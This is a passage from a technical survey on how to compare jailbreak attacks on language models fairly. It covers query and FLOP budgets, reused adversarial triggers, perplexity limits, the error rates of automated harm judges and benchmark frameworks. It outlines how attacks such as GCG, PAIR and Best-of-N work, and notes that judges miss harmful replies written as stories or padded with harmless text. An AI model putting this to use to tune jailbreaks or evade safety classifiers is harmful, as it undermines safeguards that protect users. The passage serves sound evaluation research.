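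| Attack | 60% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 / 17.5 | 4 / 30.3 |
| PAIR | 13 / 7.1 | not reached |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 / 7.5 | 82 / 20.0 |
| TAP | 8 / 16.6 | 89 / 58.5 |

ReNeLLM needs few target calls because it filters rewritten requests before sending them to the target. If a request is no longer harmful, the attacker model has to try again. Neither figure includes the calls to the filter. At 90% success, TAP is worse than Rainbow Teaming on both measures, but the choice between Rainbow Teaming and ReNeLLM depends on which kind of call is scarcer.

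Counting only calls to the target model also leaves out human work. CodeAttack's eight templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of the 200 requests across the five models, with at most eight calls per request, while Best-of-N reached 81.3% with up to 100. But someone had to invent and test CodeAttack's templates. He and colleagues acknowledge that the call count omits this effort, as well as the number of tokens and the price of using a commercial model.

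Transferred triggers would benefit even more. He and colleagues tested no token triggers, but under their rules a finished trigger would count as a fixed template and use one call per request. The search on the source model would not count toward the budget, however long it took.

### Computation as the budget

Ehghaghi and colleagues make the opposite choice and measure effort in FLOPs. They argue that a fixed number of queries treats cheap and expensive attacks as equal, although their costs can differ by orders of magnitude. FLOPs put gradient steps, attacker models and judges on one scale, and don't depend on the hardware. For a model with N parameters that processes L tokens, a forward pass takes about 2NL operations. One step of their version of GCG therefore costs

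(128 + 3) × 2NL + cost of one reply + cost of judging it.

The 128 is the number of candidates, and the 3 is an allowance for computing and using the gradient. A step of PAIR has no candidates to score, but adds a pass through the attacker model. The third attack, JailBroken, applies a random handwritten template at each step and uses compute only for the reply and the judge.

A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request. The main summary measure is the average computation at which the curve first reaches 50%, which the table gives in TFLOPs (10^12 operations). Each attack had at most ten steps.

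| Target | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, final model | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |

The ranking of attacks can also depend on whether the budget is measured in steps or computation. After ten steps on the DPO version of Tulu 3, PAIR had succeeded on 75% of requests and JailBroken on 67%, but JailBroken needed half as much computation to reach 50%. The ranking of models can change with the size of the budget. Under attack by PAIR, Qwen3-4B was more robust than its safety-trained version at low budgets and less robust at higher ones.

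Ehghaghi and colleagues also conclude that larger models mainly hinder attacks that need a lot of computation. Going from the 0.5B to the 7B version of Qwen2.5 multiplied the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate by 20 for GCG and by only 2.8 for JailBroken. Much of that difference seems to come from including the judge's computation. The 0.5B model uses about 0.25 TFLOPs to write a 250-token reply, so the judge, an 8B model, must account for nearly all of the 8 TFLOPs JailBroken used on that model. The judge uses about the same amount of computation per reply for every target. Without the judge, JailBroken's total would have risen at least 15-fold, because the 7B model needs about 15 times as much computation to write a reply of the same length. The success rates are better evidence for the conclusion. After ten steps, GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the 0.5B model to 73% on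 the 7B model, while JailBroken's fell only from 99% to 94%.

The computation an attack needs also depends on the kind of harm. Against the safety-trained Qwen model, JailBroken needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% for harassment, the category that required the most, as for cybercrime, which required the least. Averaging the total budget over a mixed set of requests hides such differences.

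The success rate of transferred GCG triggers on Qwen3-8B rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the quality of the triggers and the robustness of the target, not to a lack of computation. That may be right, but their curve covers only ten search steps, and the result could differ after 500.

According to He and colleagues, a single total in FLOPs is flawed because it combines resources that can't replace one another. At the rates Beyer and colleagues give, 10^17 FLOPs cover about 300 steps of GCG or about 26,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B. Someone attacking a model on their own computer can choose freely between the two. On a closed service, 26,000 harmful requests would probably get the attacker banned long before they used up the FLOPs. The number of calls to the target model is therefore the better main budget for attacks on closed models,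 and FLOPs are better for attacks on open ones. A transferred trigger involves both kinds of model, so a single unit can't measure the resources it uses.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published attacks into runnable code, sets no common budget. It keeps each attack's original settings because a shared limit might make an attack work in a way its inventors never intended. It then plots ASR against the average number of tokens per query. PAIR, for example, has a high ASR but uses many more tokens per query than ReNeLLM. This approach is good for checking whether attacks perform as published but less useful for ranking them, since an attack with short queries can still use many tokens in total if it sends many queries.

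### Searching for a prompt and sampling replies

An attacker can put effort into improving the prompt or into sampling more replies to the same prompt. *AdversariaLLM* records the two kinds of effort separately, each in queries, time and FLOPs. Best-of-N puts almost no effort into improving the prompt and a great deal into sampling replies, while GCG does the reverse. A single total would hide which attack suits an attacker with plenty of computation but little access to the target.

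Beyer and colleagues treat the split as something to optimise:

steps × cost per step + replies × cost per reply ≤ budget

A 256-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.8 × 10^12 FLOPs, so one GCG step takes as much compute as 87 replies. A budget of 10^17 FLOPs covers 303 steps and one reply, or 300 steps and about 260 replies. Giving up the last three steps is worthwhile because it shortens the search by only 1% and allows about 260 chances instead of one.

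To test this, they ran five attacks on four open models, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled many replies to each. At equal computation, shifting effort from searching for prompts to sampling replies raised success by up to 37 percentage points. In the best cases, it also matched the original success rate with about a hundredth of the computation. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced later prompts that worked better than the first. The other attacks seem to owe much of their success to a good starting prompt or to repeated attempts.

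Sampling also changed which model looked safer. Against GCG, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful reply to 25% of requests with one sample and 73% with 50, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 32% to 65%. With 100 requests, each gap between the models is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the reversal could be chance, but the rise on both models is too large to be explained that way.

More samples also raise success without any trigger. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 12% of unmodified requests with one sample, 31% with ten and 44% with 100. So the GCG trigger added 20 points with one sample, and between 21 and 34 points with 50. If a team compared 50 samples with the trigger to one sample without it, the apparent gain would be 53 points. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, half of the requests similarly drew at least one harmful response, according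 to their stricter judge. The baseline for ΔASR therefore needs as many attempts as the attack, as does the random-text control.

To transfer a trigger, an attacker searches for it on the source model and samples replies from the target. Replacing three search steps with 260 sampled replies doesn't help if the target is a closed model that allows only a few calls.

### Spreading the cost of a reused trigger

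An attacker who finds a trigger that works on many prompts pays for the search only once. The cost per prompt is

(number of searches × cost of one search) / number of prompts + cost of the replies.

Suppose one search takes 10^17 FLOPs and the attacker has 200 prompts. If the target is an 8B model, generating its replies adds less than 1% to the compute in the first row below, so the table leaves the replies out.

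| Method | Total for 200 prompts | Per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One search, with the trigger reused | 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 |
| A fresh search for every prompt | 2 × 10^19 | 10^17 |
| The best of 50 searches, reused | 5 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^16 |

How a team counts compute can decide the comparison before anyone runs an attack. If the team limits both a reused trigger and a fresh GCG search to 5 × 10^14 FLOPs per prompt, the search gets only one and a half steps. If the team instead counts a full search for the reused trigger on every prompt, it overstates the trigger's compute 200-fold.

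Spreading the search compute over many prompts is legitimate when the attacker has that many prompts and the team fixed the trigger before seeing any of the test prompts. For an attacker with a single request, the search takes the full 10^17. The number of uses must come from a realistic scenario, not from the size of the benchmark. Using the 388 test prompts of the 2023 transfer study would lower the compute per prompt from 5 × 10^14 to 2.6 × 10^14 without any change in the attack. It is safer to report the total compute and the number of uses separately, so that readers can do the division for their own case.

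The trigger also has to keep working. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that uses zero FLOPs. They argue that developers will probably patch such prompts in newer models, so this advantage won't last. Other attacks, including AutoDAN, raise the same accounting problem because they start from prompts that somebody wrote or optimised earlier. If a team spreads the compute for a trigger search over many prompts, it should also spread the compute for AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library over every request that uses it.

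Failed searches belong in the total. If a team keeps the best of 50 triggers, it has paid for 50 searches, and the cost per prompt in the example rises 50-fold. (Computation spent on tuning hyperparameters needs a separate total, since it pays for a method and not for a particular trigger.)

The target calls used to choose the trigger also count toward the attack's budget. Trying 50 triggers on 50 requests took 2,500 calls, or 12.5 for each of the 200 test prompts, so an attack that appears to use one call per prompt actually uses 13.5. Comparing it with TAP and Best-of-N at one call per prompt would be very unfair to them, because going from one call to ten raised their average success over five models from 16.4% to 45.2% for TAP and from 9.2% to 38.4% for Best-of-N.

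Those 2,500 calls would use very little of a budget measured in FLOPs. On an 8B target they would take about 10^16 FLOPs, a tenth of what one search takes. If the team chose its trigger on separate validation models, it would make no target calls at that stage, but the 50 searches would still count against its budget.

### Limits on the trigger itself

Attacks can also differ in how long their triggers are allowed to be. Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG with triggers of 20 tokens and BEAST with up to 40, while AutoDAN had no length limit. Longer triggers are more effective, but each evaluation takes more compute because the compute for a forward pass grows with the number of tokens.

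A length limit in tokens should specify which model's tokenizer to use, since the source and target models may have different ones. A limit in characters avoids this problem.

Boreiko and colleagues propose a limit on how unlikely the text may be. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code, and estimated the probability of each token from the one before it:

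p(second token | first token) = count of the pair / count of the first token

They add one to each count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7).

If every pair had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000. An attack breaks the rule if any window in its prompt has a perplexity of 38,276 or more. In ordinary text, 99.9% of windows fall below this threshold. The limit is the same for every target model because it depends only on these counts, not on the target's own predictions.

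The researchers applied the limit to five attacks on ten models. PRS, the strongest attack, uses random search to find a trigger within a handwritten template. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) without the limit, with the limit imposed on finished attacks, and with each attack adapted to search only for prompts within the limit.

| Attack | No limit | Limit imposed afterwards | Attack adapted to the limit |
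|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% for GCG is the average of the ten published results. The paper prints 9%, which appears to be their sum.

Applying the limit only after the attacks have run moves PRS and GCG from the top of the ranking to the bottom. When every attack can adapt to the limit, the original order returns. Filtering only the finished prompts would therefore wrongly suggest that readable attacks are stronger than gibberish ones, because the gibberish attacks were not optimized to avoid rare pairs of tokens.

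How effective a limit on the input looks also depends on the attack's compute budget. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a limit, using a median of 3.4 × 10^16 FLOPs. With the token-pair limit, it succeeded 62% of the time and used 5.2 × 10^16. With a limit based on Llama 2's own predictions, it also succeeded 62% of the time but used 2.3 × 10^17, so under a tight budget this limit would have looked like a much better defence than the token-pair limit.

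Boreiko and colleagues think the extra compute an attack needs gives a false sense of security, but Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that raising the compute needed could protect a model, as could making attacks fail. Reusable triggers support the first view, because if one trigger works on 200 prompts, a fivefold increase in search compute adds very little per prompt.

*AdversariaLLM* questions whether limits on the input make sense for language models. In research on images, attackers may change each pixel only slightly, so that people don't notice, but a chatbot's user can usually type anything. A likelihood limit also treats languages unequally. The one proposed here rejected 0.3% of a set of English requests, 29% of their German translations and 69% of their Finnish translations. It therefore makes most sense for English prompts and for comparisons that assume the target has such a filter.

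## Deciding what counts as a success

Even with equal tuning and equal budgets, two attacks can have success rates that measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that this happens often, and that many claims about which attack is stronger or which model is safer don't follow from the figures used to support them.

They compare an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment, doctors want to know what this implies for future patients. A team that reports 65% for its own attack and 40% for a rival also wants to draw a conclusion about prompts it never tried. The ASR is an estimate of an underlying probability of success, which depends on three things:

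- **The success criterion:** which replies count as harmful answers to the request.
- **The population of prompts:** the kinds of request that the claim is about.
- **The conditions:** the attacker's access and resources, the model's settings, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

An experiment uses a judge to approximate the criterion and a benchmark to approximate the population. Comparing two ASRs makes sense if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each ASR measures its own accurately. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails the first requirement, no matter how many patients are studied. A criterion can also be precise but bad. For example, a team could perfectly measure whether replies contain the word "hibiscus", but that would be a poor definition of a harmful reply.

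### One response or the best of many

Their main example is a 2023 comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies only the settings the model uses to choose its words. On Llama2-13B-Chat, the published success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got eight at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a classifier to pick the most promising one.

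If a request has a 1% chance of success on each response, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

This is the any-of-K rate again, with responses in place of triggers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest comparing Generation Exploitation with the best result from 392 of the 500 triggers that GCG passes through in its search. Sampling 392 responses to GCG's final prompt would also have taken little computation, about as much as five more GCG steps at the rates given earlier for Llama 3.1 8B.

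To measure how much the settings themselves contribute, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat with the same 100 harmful requests. They drew 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

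Temperature (T) controls how much chance enters into each word. The model gives every token a score, and

p(token) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens.

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature near zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose a model can open its reply only with a refusal or an agreement, and an agreement always leads to a harmful answer. On 20 easy prompts, the agreement scores 3 higher than the refusal, and on 80 hard prompts, it scores 6 lower.

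| Success rate | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts, one response | 95% | 82% |
| Hard prompts, one response | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| All prompts, one response | 19% | 20% |
| All prompts, best of 49 | 29% | 93% |

Doubling the temperature hardly changes the average, because the easy prompts lose about as much as the hard ones gain. But it more than triples the best-of-49 rate, because a 4.7% chance repeated 49 times usually produces a success. In Chouldechova and colleagues' data, higher temperatures likewise made success less likely on many requests but moved more requests from almost no chance to a small one.

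Sampling many responses to an unmodified request is a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, giving them about 50 attempts per request but trying each unmodified request only once. On Llama2-7B-Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time, most attacks less than 60%, and the best attack 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request at temperature 2 and reached 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point difference between this result and the best attack means little. Text sampled at temperature 2 can also be quite incoherent, and the judge may have wrongly counted some responses as successes.

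### Requests that a model should answer

Another cause of the 31% is that some of the requests don't violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, and in some categories models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without any attack. The adult-content category, for example, includes requests for tips on using dating apps and for an explanation of how subscription sites charge.

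Chu and colleagues also reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found that answering would clearly violate it for one, was borderline for seven and was acceptable for two. Even a judge that perfectly identified when a model had complied with a request would give a misleading attack success rate (ASR) on these prompts.

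### Four kinds of judge

The simplest way to judge replies is to search them for refusal phrases. Any reply that contains none of the listed phrases counts as a success, even if it is a string of random words. The list that Meade and colleagues took from the 2023 study includes apologies, but also "illegal", "unethical", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", so a reply that gives full instructions counts as a failure if it adds that the act is illegal.

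A safety classifier such as Llama-Guard labels a reply safe or unsafe. A graded rubric such as StrongREJECT, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, gives a score, so the team has to choose a cut-off. Human judges can apply any criterion, but they are slow and need it in writing. The table shows how each kind of judge tends to treat three kinds of reply that are hard to classify.

| Judge | Nonsense | Partial compliance | Answer to a different question |
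|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | Success | Failure if the reply includes a listed phrase, otherwise success | Success |
| Safety classifier | Usually a failure, but strange text can fool it | Depends on its training examples | Success if the text is harmful in itself |
| Graded rubric | Low score, if the judge notices | Middling score, so the cut-off decides | Low score, if the rubric covers relevance |
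| People | Failure, if the criterion requires a usable answer | Depends on the written criterion | Failure, if they can see the request |

Meade and colleagues give an example of the last column. They transferred a trigger between two Starling models and attached it to a request about shoplifting. The reply opened agreeably and then gave advice on how to avoid theft. It would count as a success under the phrase list because it contains none of the listed phrases. They also acknowledge that they never checked whether harmful replies were relevant to the request, so some of the successes counted using Llama-Guard may be off-topic.

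Undercounts can be just as large. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a persuasion-based attack had a 0% success rate on every model when judged by the phrase list, but up to 43% on GPT models when judged by a newer method.

The choice of judge also matters in the dispute over transfer. Meade and colleagues scored their transfer tests with both Llama-Guard and the phrase list. Their finding of near-zero transfer to preference-optimised open models is based on Llama-Guard scores, while their finding of transfer to GPT-3.5 is based on the phrase list. The GPT-3.5 result is therefore stronger evidence that triggers stopped the model from refusing than that they produced harmful answers.

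Scores on source models were also higher with the phrase list than with Llama-Guard. In the replication with the phrase list, triggers succeeded on an average of 88.5% of training prompts on Vicuna-7B and 50% on Llama2-7B-Chat. With Llama-Guard, most triggers had a ΔASR of about 50% or less on their own source models. The judge probably explains only part of this difference, since the Llama-Guard tests also used more varied prompts, covered more models and subtracted the success rate without a trigger.

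### How judge errors favour one attack

Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per prompt, the expected result is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two attacks each truly succeed on 20% of prompts, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of the real successes for each. Attack A produces ordinary refusals when it fails, and the judge wrongly counts 2% of them as successes. Attack B uses gibberish triggers that lead to rambling replies, and the judge wrongly counts 15% of its failures as successes.

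A: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 19.6%

B: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 30.0%

B appears to lead by 10 points. With 1,000 prompts per attack, the lead would be more than five standard errors, so a significance test would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second, the expected ASR is 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

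In practice, a judge's errors seem to depend on which model it is judging. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for compliance, but rarely made that mistake on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%.

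Best-of-many scoring makes false positives much more likely. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to a certain request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the errors are independent, the judge has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 replies, the same as if each reply had a 1% chance of being a real success. Judges probably repeat their mistakes on similar replies, so the actual figure would be lower, but an attack that samples many replies still gets more false positives than one that samples a single reply.

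A team that knows the error rates can undo the bias by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For attack B, this gives (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 20%, which is the true rate. But the team needs separate error rates for each combination of attack and target model. To get them, people have to label some of the replies the judge flagged and some of those it passed.

### Two audits of automated judges

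Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether writing style alone can change a judge's verdict. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies that people had already labelled, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. New human labels agreed with the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed what was harmful. They then ran four judges on every version, and the judges had the most trouble with the stories.

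| Judge | Harmful replies missed: original → story | Harmless replies flagged: original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

Each percentage comes from 50 replies, so one reply accounts for 2 points. The 24-point rise for the HarmBench classifier represents 12 replies, too many to attribute to chance. If an attack truly succeeds half the time, this classifier would give an ASR of 55% when the replies are in an ordinary style and 39% when they are stories. An attack that sets requests inside fictional scenes could therefore look weaker than it is.

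Eiras and colleagues also placed harmless text before and after each reply without removing anything. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original replies, then missed every harmful one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit under attack conditions. The researchers tested four open models on 100 HarmBench requests, both unmodified and attacked with Best-of-N, PAIR, GCG and REINFORCE-GCG. StrongREJECT scored all the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those that scored above 0.5. The labels ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and a label of 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher counted as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work still counted if the reply was an attempt to comply.

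People rated 1,437 of these replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of the replies it had flagged. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also says that higher ratings were rarer, which fits the counts.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was below 60%. On replies to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27B version of Gemma. Changing the cut-off didn't help much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 for REINFORCE-GCG to 0.64 for GCG. Taking a vote wouldn't help either, because on some requests nearly all the judges were wrong.

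To correct the published kind of ASR, the researchers multiplied it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from first place to last. The correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged reply. If Best-of-N collected five flagged replies to a request and each had an independent 22% chance of being real, at least one would be real 71% of the time. The correction also doesn't account for successes that StrongREJECT missed, since people labelled only the replies it flagged.

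REINFORCE-GCG uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search, so it can improve its score by finding replies that the judge misclassifies. The final test therefore needs a different judge, one that doesn't tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why another check found 98.65% agreement

In their study of GCG triggers, Ball and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with written instructions to classify replies as successes or failures. A research assistant checked 2,000 of the model's verdicts, 557 successes and 1,443 failures, and agreed with 98.65% of them.

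The choice of replies explains part of the contrast with the 2026 audit. Most failed attacks end in a plain refusal, which any reasonable judge recognises. If 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals, a judge that is right on only half of the other 100 is still 95% accurate overall. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out nearly all the easy cases because people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. The near-chance accuracy it reports therefore applies to difficult replies, not to all replies under attack.

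That can't be the whole explanation. Agreement of 98.65% leaves 27 disagreements. Even if all 27 were among the 557 successes, the assistant would have confirmed 95% of the successes, compared with 22% in the other audit.

The number of attempts probably has a large effect on how often a judge's flags are correct. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 30% of the replies are harmful, 97% of its flags are correct, but if one reply in 1,000 is harmful, only 8% are. In the 2026 audit, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them failed, so StrongREJECT had many chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake.

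The judges and the labelling also differed. Ball and colleagues write that the assistant "verified" the labels. If the assistant saw the judge's verdict first, agreement would tend to be higher than between two independent readings. Running both judges on the same replies, and having people label those replies without seeing the verdicts, would separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the 98.65% is decent support for one judge on GCG replies from four models, but weak evidence of how well that judge would work on Best-of-N replies.

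### Response length

Meade and colleagues used greedy decoding and cut every reply off after 64 tokens, roughly 50 words. A reply that short mostly shows a judge whether the model has started to comply. HarmBench found that the measured attack success rate falls as replies get longer, and now fixes the length for every model.

Chouldechova and colleagues suspect judge error here, since adding text to a harmful reply shouldn't make it harmless. That is plausible for replies that are harmful from the start. But a short reply may contain only a promise to help, and the next few hundred tokens may turn into a refusal or drift off topic. In that case, the judge's verdict on the longer reply is more accurate. Either way, an ASR measured on 64-token replies isn't comparable to one measured on 512-token replies.

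### System prompts

System prompts complicate the 2024 transfer results because Meade and colleagues used different ones for different models. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat received a long prompt telling them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna and Guanaco received a single line about being helpful, detailed and polite, and Gemma received none.

Four of the six preference-optimised models therefore had an explicit safety instruction that most of the others lacked. This could help explain why few triggers transferred to OpenChat, which had the instruction but no preference optimisation. But it can't explain everything, because Gemma-7B resisted transferred triggers without any system prompt, and Saferpaca-7B was vulnerable even though its fine-tuning had used the same safety instruction as Llama 2. Running every model with and without the instruction would show how much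 it contributes.

### Subtracting the rate without a trigger

ΔASR has a lower maximum on models that often comply without a trigger. LIMA-7B, which Meade and colleagues fine-tuned on a small set of high-quality examples, gave harmful replies to 76% of AdvBench prompts without a trigger. Even a perfect trigger could therefore reach a ΔASR of only 24 points on LIMA-7B, compared with 100 on Llama2-7B-Chat. Reporting success only on prompts that the model refuses without a trigger helps when comparing models.

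The baseline also has to be measured on the same prompts as the attack. Without a trigger, Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies to 2.5% of requests about controversial topics and to 35% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, a set covering theft, fraud and hacking.

Subtraction removes some judge error too. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the trigger, the formula for expected ASR gives

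expected ΔASR = (TPR − FPR) × (true rate with trigger − true rate without trigger).

The false positives cancel, but the judge still understates the effect. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 15%, an actual gain of 40 percentage points would appear as 30.

The judge's errors don't cancel out of ΔASR if the trigger changes the kind of reply the judge reads. Suppose a model complies with 20% of requests with or without the trigger, and the judge detects 90% of those harmful replies. If the trigger makes the model's other replies ramble, and this raises the judge's FPR from 2% to 15%, the measured ASR rises from 19.6% to 30%. The trigger then has a ΔASR of about 10 points even though it caused no additional harmful replies. A random-text control would detect this only if the random text made the replies ramble in the same way, so people still need to read some of the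 replies that the judge counted as successes.

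## A fair comparison worked through from design to report

A team that wants to compare two attacks fairly can use the shared prompts, judges and attack code that several groups have published. These frameworks remove many sources of disagreement between studies, but they leave tuning, budgets and repeated runs mostly to each team.

### What shared frameworks fix

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier attack papers and found at least nine different test set-ups, and the attacks compared in one paper rarely appeared in another. Its benchmark has 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only, officially split into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Every model writes 512 tokens with greedy decoding. One classifier judges the replies, except for the 100 requests for copyrighted text, where a separate program checks whether the reply contains that text. Teams may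 not tune on the test requests or on requests that mean the same thing. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and found that no attack worked well on all of them, though every model was vulnerable to at least one.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) put more emphasis on records in *JailbreakBench*. They store the prompts, replies and verdicts for each submitted attack. They also ban submitters from using the benchmark's judge inside an attack, but they don't limit an attack's settings, not even trigger length. They give no query counts for transferred triggers because they consider it unclear how to count the queries.

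*AdversariaLLM* deals with errors in the attack code. A trigger search works on tokens, but an attacker can send only text. When the tokenizer reads that text, neighbouring tokens may merge, so the model receives a different sequence from the one the search optimised. Older tools checked for merges within the trigger but missed those where the trigger meets the request or the chat template. In 3,000 GCG runs, *AdversariaLLM*'s stricter check rejected about 2% more candidates, and 94% of the runs had at least one of these extra rejections. Together with other corrections to token handling, the check raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models.

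*Jailbreak Foundry* used AI agents to write code for 30 published attacks. The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. The average signed difference was only +0.26 points, but the researchers reworked only attacks that had fallen more than 10 points short, which pushed that average up. For five attacks, the agents also wrote a version from the paper alone. These versions had an average success rate of 66.5%, compared with 86.3% when the agents could also read the original code. A team that rebuilds a rival's attack from its paper could therefore unintentionally lower its success rate by about 20 points.

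| Framework | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* | Requests, data split, reply length, judge | Tuning effort, size of the budget |
| *JailbreakBench* | Requests, system prompts, chat templates, judge, stored results | Attack code and settings, query counts for transfer |
| *AdversariaLLM* | Token handling, attack code, judges, tracking of compute and queries | Size of the budget, closed models |
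| *Jailbreak Foundry* | Attack code, requests, judge | Equal tuning, a common budget, attacks that need gradients |

None of the four settles how many times to repeat a trigger search.

### Why studies fall short

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that safety evaluations are too noisy to compare, give five guidelines:

- Use large benchmarks in full, and keep small subsets for development.
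- Standardise and document details such as numerical precision, token handling and chat templates.
- Compare attacks at equal effort or at equal success rates.
- Use several judges, check some verdicts by hand, and sample replies instead of relying on greedy decoding.
- Have reviewers and conference organisers enforce these rules.

The second guideline matters because the details have large effects. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable combinations of template, token filter and precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt, and was 47% without one.

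They also explain why researchers often do less. GCG searches take so much computation that a university group may be unable to run a large benchmark. Small datasets let people test ideas quickly, and 50 prompts are enough when the effect is very large. Researchers avoid shared toolboxes because they find them inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and maintaining one earns little academic credit. Judges will never be perfect because language is ambiguous. Image generation also advanced quickly despite poor metrics, so bad measurement may slow a field less than one would expect.

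Beyer and colleagues accept much of this, but point out that if a team saves computation by testing on its own small, ad hoc subset of, say, 50 prompts, every later team has to rerun all the older attacks to compare with it. This is a strong argument against using such a subset when publishing an attack as a new standard, but it matters less for a first test of an idea.

### Stating the claim

Suppose a team has invented attack A and wants to show that its triggers transfer better than those of an older attack, B. (Both attacks are imaginary, and so are their results below.) "A is better" is too vague to test. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the team also has to say how it combines separate attempts into one success rate. It settles on this claim:

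With the same compute, one run of method A on either of two open source models produces a trigger that succeeds more often on two named target models than a trigger from one run of method B. A success is a single sampled reply that gives a usable answer to the harmful request.

In symbols, the team wants to estimate

θ = average of [P(success with A) − P(success with B)]

over requests, runs and the four pairs of source and target.

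The team still has to decide whether "requests" means the ones in the benchmark or all requests of that kind. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population they represent. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because estimates of generalised accuracy also include uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test.

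The same distinction applies to runs. A claim about an attack, unlike a claim about one published trigger, covers runs that nobody has done yet. For models, the team has to limit its claim to its two targets, because two are too few to support a claim about chat models in general.

### How many prompts and how many runs

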